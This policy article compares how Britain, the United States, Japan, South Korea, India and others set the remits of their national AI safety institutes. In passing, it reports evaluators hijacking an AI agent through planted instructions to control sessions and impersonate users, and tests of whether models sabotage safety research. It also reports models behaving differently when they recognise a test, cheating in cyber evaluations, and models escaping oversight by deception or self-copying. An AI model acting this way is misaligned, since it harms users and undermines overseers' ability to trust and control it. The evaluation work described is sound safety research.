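# Should national AI safety institutes focus on catastrophic frontier risk or on broader trust in AI?

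## What national AI safety institutes do, and how Britain and the United States changed their remits

An AI safety institute is a government-backed technical body that tests advanced AI systems and advises on their risks. Britain and the United States announced the first two within a week of each other in autumn 2023, around the time of an AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in England. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, count similar bodies in ten other countries, including France and Japan. The institutes mostly study frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time.

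The first two institutes have both changed their names. The UK's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. The descriptions of the risks each body should study changed too, and governments still disagree about which risks those should be.

### The work of an institute

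The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the British institute's founding paper, gave it three functions: evaluating AI systems, doing research and exchanging information. A fourth function, guidance for developers, has been prominent in the United States from the start. AI safety institutes are not regulators. Under the British paper, the institute would not set regulation, take responsibility for decisions to release a model, or certify any system as safe.

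Most of the founding paper is about evaluation. Companies were running most tests of advanced models themselves, and no one outside them, including governments, could verify the results. The paper also argued that only governments can run some tests related to national security, because the testers need very sensitive knowledge.

The research supports the testing and also looks for ways to make models safer. In October 2026, for instance, the AI Security Institute studied whether developers can make open models that work with proteins safer by filtering dangerous material out of the training data. The filtering worked and was selective, but further training could undo its effect.

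The British and US bodies both publish guidance on good practice. The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) sets out the practices the institute thinks developers most urgently need, though the institute says it is not seeking to mandate them. The US center publishes drafts for comment. NIST, the federal standards agency that houses it, is taking comments until February 2027 on a draft about measuring "uplift", the extra ability a person gains from using AI.

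Safety institutes inform ministers as well as companies and other governments. On November 29, 2026, the UK institute wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, who read parts of the letter to a parliamentary committee the next day. In the transcript given by Byrne (2026), *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, the institute reports that companies are using AI to build their next models and that there is evidence this speeds up development. The institute also judged that current safety methods have "significant limitations", according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

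### A pre-deployment evaluation, step by step

A pre-deployment evaluation tests a model's capabilities and safeguards before its public release. The law firm Burges Salmon has summarised one example, the British and American bodies' work in 2025 on OpenAI's GPT-5 model and its ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks on a user's behalf.

**Access.** A company must first agree to give the institute access to its models, since no law requires it to. In September 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that British access to new models was in doubt. Evaluators want versions that don't refuse requests, because when a public model refuses a question about a pathogen, they learn little about whether it could answer. NIST (2026) reports that developers frequently give the US center models with reduced or removed safeguards, and that the center's agreements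 allow for testing in classified settings. For GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI gave the UK institute "helpful-only" variants, which comply with requests that the public version would refuse. It also let the institute read the reasoning of the automated monitor that checks for misuse.

The remit takes practical effect when evaluators decide what to test for. In the OpenAI case, the UK institute tested the safeguards against biological misuse, while the US center looked for ways to hijack the agent. Neither set of tests would have revealed whether a model treats job applicants unfairly.

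The cheapest way to test a model's capability is to put hundreds of questions to it and score the answers automatically. Harder tests give the model a long task and the tools to attempt it. The results depend on the set-up. The AI Security Institute found in 2026 that raising the cap on the computing power an agent may use changes its measured capability. It also found cheating in all of its evaluations of cyber capability. A raw score can therefore be too low or too high, so evaluators have to read the record of what the model did.

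Next the evaluators test the model's safeguards by attacking them. The British team worked in rounds on GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent and found more than a dozen vulnerabilities. The American team found two new ones in ChatGPT Agent. It combined ordinary software flaws with agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that the agent reads. Under certain conditions, this let the team control a session remotely and impersonate the user. The attack succeeded about half the time.

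The institute passes its findings to the developer, which decides what to do. OpenAI fixed the two agent flaws within one business day. In response to the British findings, it changed the product, how it enforces its usage policies and how it trains the classifiers that detect misuse.

The public learns of the results last, and sometimes from the companies rather than the institute. In late 2024 the British and American institutes published joint pre-deployment evaluations of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. For the 2025 work, the AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* referred readers to accounts on the companies' blogs.

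### Three kinds of remit

A **frontier-risk remit** centres on severe harm from frontier models, including misuse that could kill large numbers of people and loss of human control over AI. One test under this remit is whether a model would sabotage AI safety research if a laboratory used it for that work. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly et al., 2026) describes software that generates working sessions which none of the tested models could reliably tell from real ones. The team varied the purpose of the research, the type of activity, the model's autonomy and whether it faced replacement. They still list models' awareness of being tested as a limitation of the method.

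A **security remit** focuses on threats to national security and crime. A typical test is a simulated cyberattack. For example, the AI Security Institute ran seven language models through two purpose-built practice networks and measured how well each could carry out a long sequence of attack steps. By the spring of 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had become the second model to complete one of the institute's multi-step attacks.

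A **trustworthiness remit** also covers fairness, privacy, transparency, misinformation and reliability in everyday use. RealityTest, which the UK institute released in June 2026, falls under this remit. It tests, in five languages and in both text and speech, whether AI systems disclose that they are AI when a user asks.

The three remits overlap, and all of them cover help with making a biological weapon. Fraud falls under a security remit, though it is rarely a catastrophe. Loss of control is central to a frontier-risk remit, but it falls under a security remit only if the government considers a model acting on its own to be a threat to the nation. RealityTest also suggests that a body can run tests that readers of its official description would not expect.

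### Britain: from "all the risks" to security

The UK institute grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, a government team then about four months old. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced the institute on October 26, 2023 (Donelan, 2023, *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*). It launched on November 2, with a mission to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI.

The UK government's launch release, *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, said the institute would explore "all the risks, from social harms like bias and misinformation" to humanity losing control of AI completely, which it called the most unlikely but extreme risk. The founding paper set out four areas for early evaluations: capabilities that help malicious users, effects on society, the strength of safeguards, and loss of control. Effects on society thus had the same standing as loss of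 control, and the government expected the list to grow.

On February 14, 2025, Peter Kyle, technology secretary in the Labour government that had since taken office, announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference. The UK government's release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, listed chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse as risks, and said the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Kyle added that the institute's work "won't change".

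| Subject | Founding texts, November 2023 | Munich release, February 14, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | Among the misuse risks to test | Named first |
| Fraud and child sexual abuse | Not named in the four areas | Named; a new criminal misuse team works with the Home Office |
| Bias and discrimination | Part of the area on society | Bias excluded |
| Privacy | Part of the area on society | Not mentioned |
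| Misinformation and trust in institutions | Named | No task; Kyle speaks of protecting institutions and democratic values from hostile users |
| Loss of control | One of the four areas | Not mentioned |
| Partner bodies | Include the Alan Turing Institute and the Ada Lovelace Institute, which study AI and its place in society | Defence laboratory, Home Office, National Cyber Security Centre |

The remit changed a good deal on paper. It no longer included the area on society, part of which was explicitly excluded and the rest not mentioned. Crime became a higher priority, and the partners came from defence and policing. Excluding freedom of speech is odd, since it was not on the founding list of things to evaluate.

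Kyle returned to loss of control just ten days later. In a written statement to Parliament on February 24, *AI Security Institute* (2025), he said that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them, and that the institute would be critical to dealing with this. Kyle (2025) made the same point that day in a letter to Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons science committee. In the letter, he also said that his department would handle bias through a funding scheme called the Fairness Innovation Challenge and its work on AI assurance, meaning ways to check that organisations adopt AI safely and responsibly.

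The statement to Parliament also described the new name as a better match for priorities the team had "always focussed on". That claim is hard to reconcile with the founding paper, but it fits what the institute had published. Its first technical results, in May 2024, covered cyber, chemical and biological capabilities, the abilities of AI agents, and safeguards. No post title on the institute's blog from February 2024 until the renaming mentions bias or discrimination.

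The institute also continued to study AI's effects on society after it was renamed. It published work on whether chatbots misinform voters, how AI systems persuade people, and these systems' tendency to flatter users. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, has one chapter on loss of control and another on societal impacts. In practice, the institute seems to have left fairness to others but kept working on how AI influences what people believe.

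The department to which Kyle had assigned the work on bias no longer exists in that form, because the UK government shared out its functions in July 2026. According to the government's fact sheet, *Machinery of Government changes*, the institute moved to the Cabinet Office, the ministry at the centre of government, while misinformation and online safety went to the culture department. The fact sheet does not list a new department for the Fairness Innovation Challenge or AI assurance.

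### The United States: from "safety and trust" to "demonstrable risks"

The American institute began inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Department of Commerce's standards agency. On November 1, 2023, the same week as President Biden's executive order on AI, the department announced the institute in *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023). It asked the institute to lead the government's work on "AI safety and trust", particularly by evaluating the most advanced models. The institute would also help develop standards for safety, security and testing, write standards for authenticating AI-generated content, and give researchers places to test for emerging risks and address "known impacts".

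The US AI Safety Institute began with a broad trustworthiness remit that included fairness and privacy, but it gave priority to frontier models. Akin Gump's *Department of Commerce to Launch US Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023), a law firm's summary, lists mitigating algorithmic discrimination and enabling AI that preserves privacy among the institute's specialities. ANSI's *Commerce Department Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety* (2024), which covers the strategy the institute published that May, describes risks ranging from national security and public safety to individual rights.

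Howard Lutnick, commerce secretary under President Trump, changed the body's remit on June 3, 2025. In the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" and gave the center six tasks. Some continued earlier work: helping industry develop voluntary standards, signing voluntary agreements with developers and coordinating with other agencies. The center would also be industry's "primary point of contact" in the government for testing and joint research on commercial AI.

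Its evaluations would focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The list is open-ended, but "demonstrable" suggests a preference for dangers that an evaluator can already show in a test. In February, Kyle had written about loss of control that Britain must not ignore risks whose full extent nobody yet knew, and Lutnick's statement has no equivalent passage.

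Other tasks were not in the founding announcement. The center would assess adversaries' AI systems, the adoption of foreign systems and the state of international competition. It would look for backdoors, which are hidden ways to control a system, and for malign foreign influence. It would also represent American interests against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad. The list no longer included discrimination, privacy or the authentication of AI-generated content, though Lutnick, unlike Kyle with bias, did not explicitly rule them out.

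FedScoop, a trade publication on government technology, judged at the time that the center's primary role was "more or less the same". That is a fair description of its functions, since it stayed within NIST and went on testing models and writing guidance. But it covered a narrower range of risks and began regularly assessing foreign models, including several Chinese ones from developers such as DeepSeek and Z.ai. In July 2026, the center and the UK institute made a preliminary assessment of another Chinese model, Kimi K3, and found that it trailed the leading closed American models in cyber capability.

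The center has since changed its name again. On September 29, 2026, President Trump ordered the executive branch to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Giella (2026) found in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that some agencies had yet to make the change. The center has done so and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The tasks listed on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page are almost word for word those of June 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI".

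## Choosing which risks the institute should cover

Britain and the United States narrowed their institutes' remits within four months of each other in 2025, and both decisions still have critics. Advocates of a frontier-risk remit mainly cite how severe the harm could be. The ministers who chose a security remit partly cited the work other public bodies already do, while advocates of a trustworthiness remit point to the harm AI is doing now. A government also has to consider how much the institute's staff and budget can cover.

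### Frontier risk

Max Tegmark, cofounder of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks, made the argument from severity bluntly in 2023, saying that once humanity is extinct, its other problems cease to matter. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the scientists behind modern AI, said the same year that he thought digital intelligence replacing humans was a more serious threat than bias and discrimination. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) quotes both men to disagree with them.

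The argument for focusing on catastrophic risk depends on the harm being irreversible. A bank that wrongly refuses someone a loan can reconsider, and a regulator can make it change its system. But deaths from an engineered pandemic can't be undone, and neither can a permanent loss of control over AI systems. Even a small chance of such an outcome may justify a lot of work.

The UK institute has early access to models and the sensitive knowledge that some national security tests need. Few universities or charities have either, so the institute can do testing that most of them can't. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) adds that a dedicated body is still worthwhile because advanced models evolve quickly and governments have a lot of catching up to do.

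The UK institute's directors have since given ministers a more urgent reason. In *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, which Burnham read from in November, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026) warned that AI capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". They also called themselves "highly uncertain" about this, according to Byrne's transcript. The Straits Times reported that they see no reliable proof that current safety methods will work on more powerful systems.

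That uncertainty is the obvious weakness of the case, since an institute could spend years preparing for something that never happens. Silva raises a more fundamental objection, that what counts as a catastrophe depends on who is defining it. Silva argues that racism against Black people, which served to justify slavery and colonialism, has been a catastrophe. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025), a philosophical paper, also rejects what it calls the "Catastrophic Conception" of the field, and argues that the best account of AI safety draws no sharp boundary between catastrophic risks and others.

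This is persuasive as an account of a field of research. A government with a fixed number of testers still has to choose which risks to cover, but it could base that choice on which tests only the state can run, rather than on how large the harm might be.

### Security, and who deals with bias

Kyle argued for the security remit partly by citing harm that had already happened. In the speech announcing the new name, *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, he described criminals who stole $25 million by using a live deepfake to pose as bank officials on a video call. He also said the new name matched what most people would expect of such an institute, but he cited no survey for this in the speech or in his letter to Onwurah.

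Kyle's claim that his department was dealing with bias elsewhere is easier to check. DSIT's own account, *The Fairness Innovation Challenge* (2025), reports that the scheme spent a little over £465,000 on four projects. It ended in March 2025, within weeks of Kyle citing it to Parliament. Kyle also cited AI assurance, and the government's roadmap for that, published later in 2025, included an £11 million fund to develop new assurance technology.

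Two regulators supported the scheme, and they have powers the institute lacks. The Information Commissioner's Office enforces data protection law and can fine organisations that break it. The Equality and Human Rights Commission can investigate employers and others it suspects of unlawful discrimination. But both mostly deal with the organisation that uses a system, while the institute has agreements with developers for access to frontier models. Kyle was right that other bodies deal with discrimination, but nothing he named gave any of them the job of checking a frontier model for bias before its release.

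Such checks would probably find bias, since DSIT reports that all four projects found some in the systems they examined. Coefficient Systems, one of the four grant holders, asked nine language models to rank CVs that were nearly identical except for the applicants' names, and repeated the exercise 200 times for each job with each model. One model favoured Black candidates for a human resources post and Asian candidates for a software engineering post.

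Another of Kyle's arguments is harder to dismiss. He said the institute's staff were scientists, not politicians, and should not be "deciding what counts as bias or discrimination". DSIT's findings partly support him. Testers have to choose among several mathematical definitions of fairness, with little guidance, and some ways of correcting a bias may break equality law. But Coefficient could measure how names changed the rankings without settling these questions, and Parliament had already used the Equality Act 2010 to define much of what counts as discrimination.

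Kyle referred people worried about bias to a separate scheme, and ministers could now respond to worries about security in the same way. On October 24, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced £100 million for a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats and £70 million for a center that will look for cyber vulnerabilities. These bodies will defend the country rather than test models, so they don't replace the institute. But the sums are hundreds of times larger than the funding for the bias scheme.

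### How people responded to the new names

The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reported British reactions on the day of the change. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute said it was unclear whether the government still had a plan for the harms it had dropped. He warned that inaction could turn the public against AI, pointing to scandals over biased systems in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain. Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking charity Full Fact called the change a "disappointing downgrade" of ethics.

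Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the industry, objected for a different reason. In the AI Now Institute statement, she welcomed signs that the UK institute might investigate the dangers of using frontier models in defence, but worried that superficial checks "under the banner of security" would clear those models before they were ready. She wanted evaluators to be insulated from partnerships with industry. So an institute focused on security could fail at that task, even if one accepts leaving bias to others.

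At least one group that wants more oversight of AI received the American change more warmly. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* reports that Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the institute's core mission was continuing under a new name and asked lawmakers to give it enough resources and authority. In an opinion piece a month later, Carvao (2025) saw a turn from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and global competitiveness. Both have a point, because the center's priorities did change, as Carvao says, while the functions Carson was mostly talking about hardly did.

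### Loss of control under a security remit

British ministers say that a security remit covers loss of control, even though it can happen without anyone intending harm. The press release on the institute's renaming did not mention it, but in a speech that day Kyle listed it among the institute's topics and said that losing control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic". When asked about AI evading human control in a parliamentary question on national security in March 2026, Narayan described the institute's work (Narayan, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Burnham made human control of AI the "core principle" of an appeal to other countries (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026).

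Catastrophic frontier risk and broader trust in AI overlap most in cyberattacks. In Byrne's transcript, Burnham says that public and private organisations reported more AI-assisted attacks to the National Cyber Security Centre in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined. These reports are not evidence about models acting on their own.

Whether a person or a model was behind an attack makes little difference to the owner of the hacked system. An institute with a security remit would have good reason to study both kinds of attack, and could use many of the same tests for each.

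Other forms of losing control look much less like an attack. If a company hands more and more of its research to AI, its staff may gradually lose the ability to check the work. Lutnick's "demonstrable risks" would hardly cover that. Britain's institute can keep working on loss of control as long as ministers read "security" broadly. A government that wants its institute to work on loss of control would do better to name it in the mandate.

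The UK AI Security Institute's work on persuasion also goes beyond what the institute's name suggests. Its home page features a study in *Science* that used large-scale experiments to examine how conversational AI persuades people. The page also features a comparison of cyber capabilities, which found that recent open models perform about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The persuasion study can count as security research, because a hostile state might use chatbots to influence voters, but the results matter just as much for ordinary companies and political parties. The institute lists "public safety" alongside national security, which leaves room for both concerns.

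### Trustworthiness

The main British case for a broad remit is the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* (2024), which predates the renaming. It draws on conversations with dozens of people who work in evaluation and related fields, and concludes that testing a model cannot establish whether the products built on it are safe in real conditions.

The Ada Lovelace Institute argues that developers can game a test, for instance by training a model on the questions, and that current methods are especially poor at detecting effects on minority communities. Small changes to a product can also alter a model's behaviour unpredictably, so a test of one version may be a poor guide to the version people use. Most fundamentally, safety depends on the setting. People who test a new drug know fairly well how doctors will use it, whereas a general-purpose model might be used almost anywhere. The Ada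 Lovelace Institute therefore wanted the UK institute to work with sector regulators and test products in use, including systems below the frontier.

Harms of this kind are also better documented than loss of control. Silva cites a health algorithm in real use that referred too few Black patients, and research that found covert racism in how language models treat dialect.

A national institute isn't necessarily the right body to do the testing. Coefficient, a private company with a share of a small grant, measured bias in language models with made-up CVs. Such tests need no secret knowledge and, once a model is public, no special access, so universities and regulators could run them too. The case for using the institute is stronger before a model's release, when few others have access to it.

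Silva's paper measures more broadly what safety researchers leave out. Silva used language models to classify the abstracts of 69,290 papers accepted at ten leading AI conferences between 2020 and 2025. Safety research grew from 0.5 percent of the papers to 6.4 percent. Only 11 percent of the safety papers mentioned harm to people or social groups, compared with 78 percent of the ethics papers. About 1 percent of the safety papers studied people, and even fewer examined deployed systems.

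Part of that gap comes from the definitions. Silva generally counted work on social bias in language models as ethics, and did not count catastrophic risk by itself as harm to people. Silva acknowledges the first choice and checks the results on race with other measures. Only eight of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned race. However, these are conference papers, and a government institute may choose its subjects differently.

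Silva also found that only 28 safety papers, or 1.3 percent, were mainly about AI control, deception by models, dangerous capabilities or biological risk. Silva finds this surprising because the field's usual justification is the risk of catastrophe. The figure could also support a focus on catastrophic risk, since it may mean that academic researchers are neglecting these subjects and that a public institute should take them up, although AI companies and institutes publish much of their work outside conferences.

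Several papers that Silva reviewed found that toxic-language filters and safety training worked badly for certain groups, especially speakers of African American English. An institute that already attacks a model's safeguards to test them could also check whether they wrongly block harmless requests from some groups more than others. This modest addition would bring fairness into frontier testing, and it would fit even a narrow remit because it concerns how well the safeguards work.

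### What breadth would cost

The US center has about $15 million for 2026, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Congress appropriated $10 million of that, and the rest is half of a two-year government loan. The UK institute has a little under $90 million and more than three times as many staff as the US center. DSIT (2026) said the UK institute had over 100 technical staff and had tested more than 30 advanced models.

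The figures below show what could happen if the government moved half of the American center's budget to trustworthiness. They are calculated as if the center now spent equal amounts on four kinds of work, its total budget stayed the same, and output fell in proportion to spending. The center doesn't divide its money this way, so the figures are only an illustration. In one version, the center cuts all four kinds of work equally, and in the other it protects its guidance and its agreements with developers, because it needs the agreements to test new models early.

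| Work, in millions of dollars | Now | Equal cuts | Guidance and agreements protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber capabilities | 3.75 | 1.88 | 1.25 |
| Biological and chemical risks | 3.75 | 1.88 | 1.25 |
| Foreign models | 3.75 | 1.88 | 1.25 |
| Guidance and agreements | 3.75 | 1.88 | 3.75 |
| Trustworthiness | 0 | 7.50 | 7.50 |

In the second version, testing in the three existing areas falls by two-thirds. If the center has roughly 30 technical staff, as the comparison with Britain suggests, the number working on those areas would drop from about 22 to seven or eight. The center would probably have to give up at least one area, because two or three people per area could hardly keep up with new models. The same $7.5 million would be only about 8 percent of the UK institute's budget, and the Treasury has since announced another £120 million for it.

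Half is an extreme choice. At an exchange rate of $1.30 to the pound, the four British fairness projects cost about $600,000 in total, or 4 percent of the American center's budget. For that price the center could learn something about bias in widely used models and keep nearly all its present work. It could not supervise AI across banking, health care and employment, because established safety regulators typically cost more than £100 million a year each, by the Ada Lovelace Institute's estimate. That is well beyond the center's means and would strain even the British institute.

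An institute's findings also depend on more than its budget. Transformer notes that the developers' reports on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models list several vulnerabilities found by the UK institute and none found by the US center. The US center's smaller budget is one likely reason, but the White House had also sidelined the center.

### Widening the British remit to assurance

Cavanaugh and Camilleri propose broadening the UK institute's work while relying largely on staff at other organisations. They want the institute to support the private firms that check AI systems for customers, a business that already adds more than £1 billion a year to the British economy. The institute would develop Inspect, its free evaluation software, into a standard tool for the industry. It would also help set requirements for firms that evaluate AI used in critical infrastructure. The UK Accreditation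 Service, a separate body, could then certify the firms that met them.

This would keep the institute out of certification, in line with its founding paper, while extending its influence to systems in everyday use. Cavanaugh and Camilleri accept that widening the remit would take a deliberate political decision, but they think no other public body is better placed. The approach might do little about bias unless the requirements covered it. Khlaaf's concern about ties to industry would also apply, since the institute would be helping an industry to grow while shaping its standards.

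They also warn against overstretching the technical staff, whom they consider the institute's most critical asset. They think the institute should not become a research funder or lead the adoption of AI in public services. They point out that doing less testing before release would free some staff for assurance. But private firms would find that testing the hardest work to take over, because they lack the government's knowledge of weapons and cyberattacks.

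## Fitting the remit to the country and agreeing a shared agenda

Most governments have far fewer testers than Britain, and no company of their own that builds frontier models. South Korea's institute has six technical evaluators, compared with 200 in Britain and 34 in the United States, according to *AI 안전 평가 인력 英 200명·美 34명…한국은 고작 ‘6명’* (2026), a report in the Korean business daily 이데일리. The newspaper may have counted British staff more broadly than DSIT does, but the gap is large either way. An institute that small has to decide what others won't do for it, which depends on the laws and regulators its country already has.

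### Japan: a checklist for companies

Japan founded its institute in February 2024 inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body under the economy ministry. The institute coordinates the AI safety work of other ministries and research bodies. In September 2024, it introduced *AIセーフティに関する評価観点ガイド* (2024), a guide that companies can use to evaluate their own systems.

The guide takes six principles from business guidelines that the Japanese government had issued that April: human-centredness, safety, fairness, privacy, security and transparency. The institute turned these into ten "evaluation perspectives", and in July 2026 it added an eleventh for AI agents. Japan AISI's *AIセーフティに関する評価観点ガイド* (2026) describes what a company should aim for under each perspective.

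| Perspective | What the company should achieve |
|---|---|
| Control of toxic output | The system limits information about terrorism and crime, and offensive language |
| Misinformation, disinformation and manipulation | It checks facts before answering and does not steer users' decisions |
| Fairness and inclusion | Its output is free of bias and easy to understand |
| High-risk and unintended use | Use outside the intended purpose causes no harm |
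| Privacy protection | Protection matches the importance of the data |
| Security | Attackers cannot extract secrets, alter the system or stop it |
| Explainability | People can check the grounds for an output, within technical limits |
| Robustness | The system stays stable when it receives hostile or garbled input |
| Data quality | Training data is sound and its origin is on record |
| Verifiability | Checks are possible from training through to use |
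| Observation and control (2026) | Agents keep to their goals and do no damage through other systems |

The summary puts terrorism in the same row as offensive language and doesn't distinguish mass-casualty weapons from lesser crimes. Loss of control appeared only when the last row was added, and in the context of ordinary products. The institute collected more than 200 descriptions of risk from 34 publications on agents and concluded that some didn't fit the existing perspectives. One of the new checks is whether a company can observe and stop an agent that deletes files or gives itself more privileges. Another, under high-risk use, is whether users know they are dealing with a machine, since they may come to depend on it emotionally.

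A note in the guide extends "societal risk" to psychological and economic harm, and cites the British institute's founding paper. Japan has kept this broad scope, though Britain later gave it up.

Japan's institute can include eleven perspectives in its guide because companies do the testing. The guide assigns evaluation mainly to managers at the firm that develops or provides the system, and recommends outside experts as a useful addition. Japan AISI (2025) also calls on firms to repeat their evaluations at suitable stages. Listing eleven perspectives takes the institute little more work than listing three would, but the guide gives it no means of checking the results. The guide covers effects on users and on the outside systems that an AI can reach, but not effects on the wider society.

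### South Korea: a law that divides the work

South Korea's government set up its institute in November 2024, a month before the National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act. CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), an English translation, gives January 22, 2026 as the law's effective date. Article 12 puts the institute under the Ministry of Science and ICT. ITIF's *One Law Sets South Korea’s AI Policy* (2025) summarises the institute's tasks as analysing risks, developing standards and technology for evaluating safety, and cooperating with other countries.

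Other articles cover much of what a trustworthiness remit would. Under Article 31, companies must tell users when a product relies on generative AI. Articles 33 to 35 concern "high-impact" AI, which includes systems that judge job applicants or loan requests. Article 32 requires companies whose systems were trained with more than a set amount of computation to assess and reduce the risks, and to report to the ministry. Officials called this the first law of its kind for frontier AI, according to *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026).

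The ministry, not the institute, investigates breaches of these duties. Privacy has its own regulator. In February 2025 it announced a temporary suspension of new downloads of the Chinese DeepSeek app, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea's New AI Framework Act*. In *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea*, DLA Piper expects other regulators to keep handling issues in their own areas too.

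Because other bodies are assigned so much, the institute could concentrate on severe risks, and to some extent it does. Korea AISI's *AI Safety Assessment* gives two examples of risks that need national management: models that could help someone make chemical or biological weapons, and models that could escape human oversight through deception or by copying themselves. Both examples follow the wording that ministers agreed at the Seoul summit in May 2024.

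But Korea AISI's *Vision & Mission* lists eleven tasks, including safety consulting for Korean companies and assessing AI's effects on employment. Its *AI Safety Policy* adds research on ethics and AI literacy. The first director, Kim Myung-joo, began by building a risk management system with domestic firms including LG, according to Asia Business Daily's *AI Safety Research Director*. Much of this is policy work that doesn't need evaluators, though six people would still struggle to test models for even the two severe risks.

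South Korea also depends on models from abroad. Ha Jung-woo, a senior official on the president's AI strategy council, warned in August 2026 that export controls on the best models could return at any time (Nam, 2026, *New AI policy chief warns of export control risks*). Ha pointed to American controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 that June. Such controls could cut off the institute's testers as well as Korean businesses.

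In the same month as those controls, the institute signed an agreement with OpenAI to exchange technical information and develop an assessment framework that reflects the Korean language and Korean society. *S. Korea Forges AI Security Alliance with OpenAI* (2026) describes it as the company's fourth such partnership, after those with the United States, Britain and Japan. This looks like a good use of a small staff, because the British and American bodies are unlikely to do Korean-specific testing. Neighbouring countries can share some of the other work. On October 8 and 9, 2026, about 30 people from the Japanese and South Korean institutes held their first joint technical workshop, where the Koreans presented their work on attacking models that handle more than text (春夏冬 (2026), in *日韓のAI安全機関が初の合同技術会合*).

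ITIF, an American think tank, considers the Act's rules too blunt. It wants to drop the computation threshold in Article 32 and have the institute test products already in use in high-impact sectors, track failures and publish what it finds. The Ada Lovelace Institute wanted much the same in Britain. However, six evaluators could hardly cover health care, energy and hiring.

### India: a hub, its spokes and the case for local testing

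India announced its institute in January 2025 and designed it from the start to rely on other organisations. IndiaAI's *India Takes the Lead* (2025) calls the design "hub and spoke". The hub belongs to the IndiaAI Mission, the government's AI programme. The spokes are universities, research bodies, companies and startups, each of which sets up a "cell" to do the work the hub assigns. The call for partners opened on May 9, 2025, and the government later extended the deadline by a month, to July 9.

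In that call, IndiaAI set out a four-part mandate: developing Indian tools and benchmarks, writing frameworks specific to India, training people, and preparing the country for "next-generation AI systems". Only the last comes close to frontier risk. The stated aim is safety research "relevant to the developing world" and research on AI that is inclusive as well as secure.

Domestic politics partly explains India's design. An essay for the Carnegie Endowment (2024) found that many in India saw safety institutes as rule-making bodies and feared another layer of bureaucracy. Its author asked why India should follow a foreign model at all. A hub that hands out research projects is less threatening than a new regulator, and it draws on expertise India already has.

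Tech Policy Press' *India's AI Safety Institute* makes a stronger argument that AI's effects differ between cultures, so India's institute should look for harm within the country's own social and linguistic setting. A bias test that compares Black and white Americans, for example, won't detect caste prejudice. A chatbot that gives sound medical advice in English may give worse advice in Tamil, and the person asking may have no doctor nearby to correct it. Testers in London or Washington are poorly placed to find either problem.

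This is a reason to divide the work between countries even if catastrophic risks are important. Language also matters for those risks, because a safeguard that blocks a dangerous request in English is of little use if the same request succeeds in Hindi.

The hub-and-spoke design also has weaknesses. Secrets about weapons are harder to protect when an institute's testers work in many separate organisations, and a developer may hesitate to give such an institute an unreleased model. Companies can also become spokes, so a firm might help develop the benchmarks for its own products.

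The institute has since gained a clearer place in government. The *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025) made it responsible for technical validation and safety research, and gave strategy to a new governance group and an expert committee. In March 2026 the government's magazine, New India Samachar (2026), still described the institute's tools and frameworks as under development.

### Singapore, Canada, France and Australia

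These four governments also fitted their institutes to organisations they already had.

| | Singapore | Canada | France | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 2024 | 2024 | 2025 | Announced in November 2025 |
| Host | Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University | Federal industry department | Prime minister's defence and security secretariat, with the economy ministry's enterprise directorate | Federal industry department |
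| Remit | Testing, safer model design and trust in AI | Scientific understanding of risks from advanced AI | National security risks, reliability of models, support for regulation | Emerging capabilities, risks and harms |
| Funding | S$50 million for the host centre | C$50 million over five years | No separate budget at launch; members contribute | A$29.9 million |
| Main work | Tests of complete systems and in several languages | Research through the institute CIFAR and the National Research Council | Coordinating four existing technical bodies | Monitoring, testing and advice to regulators |

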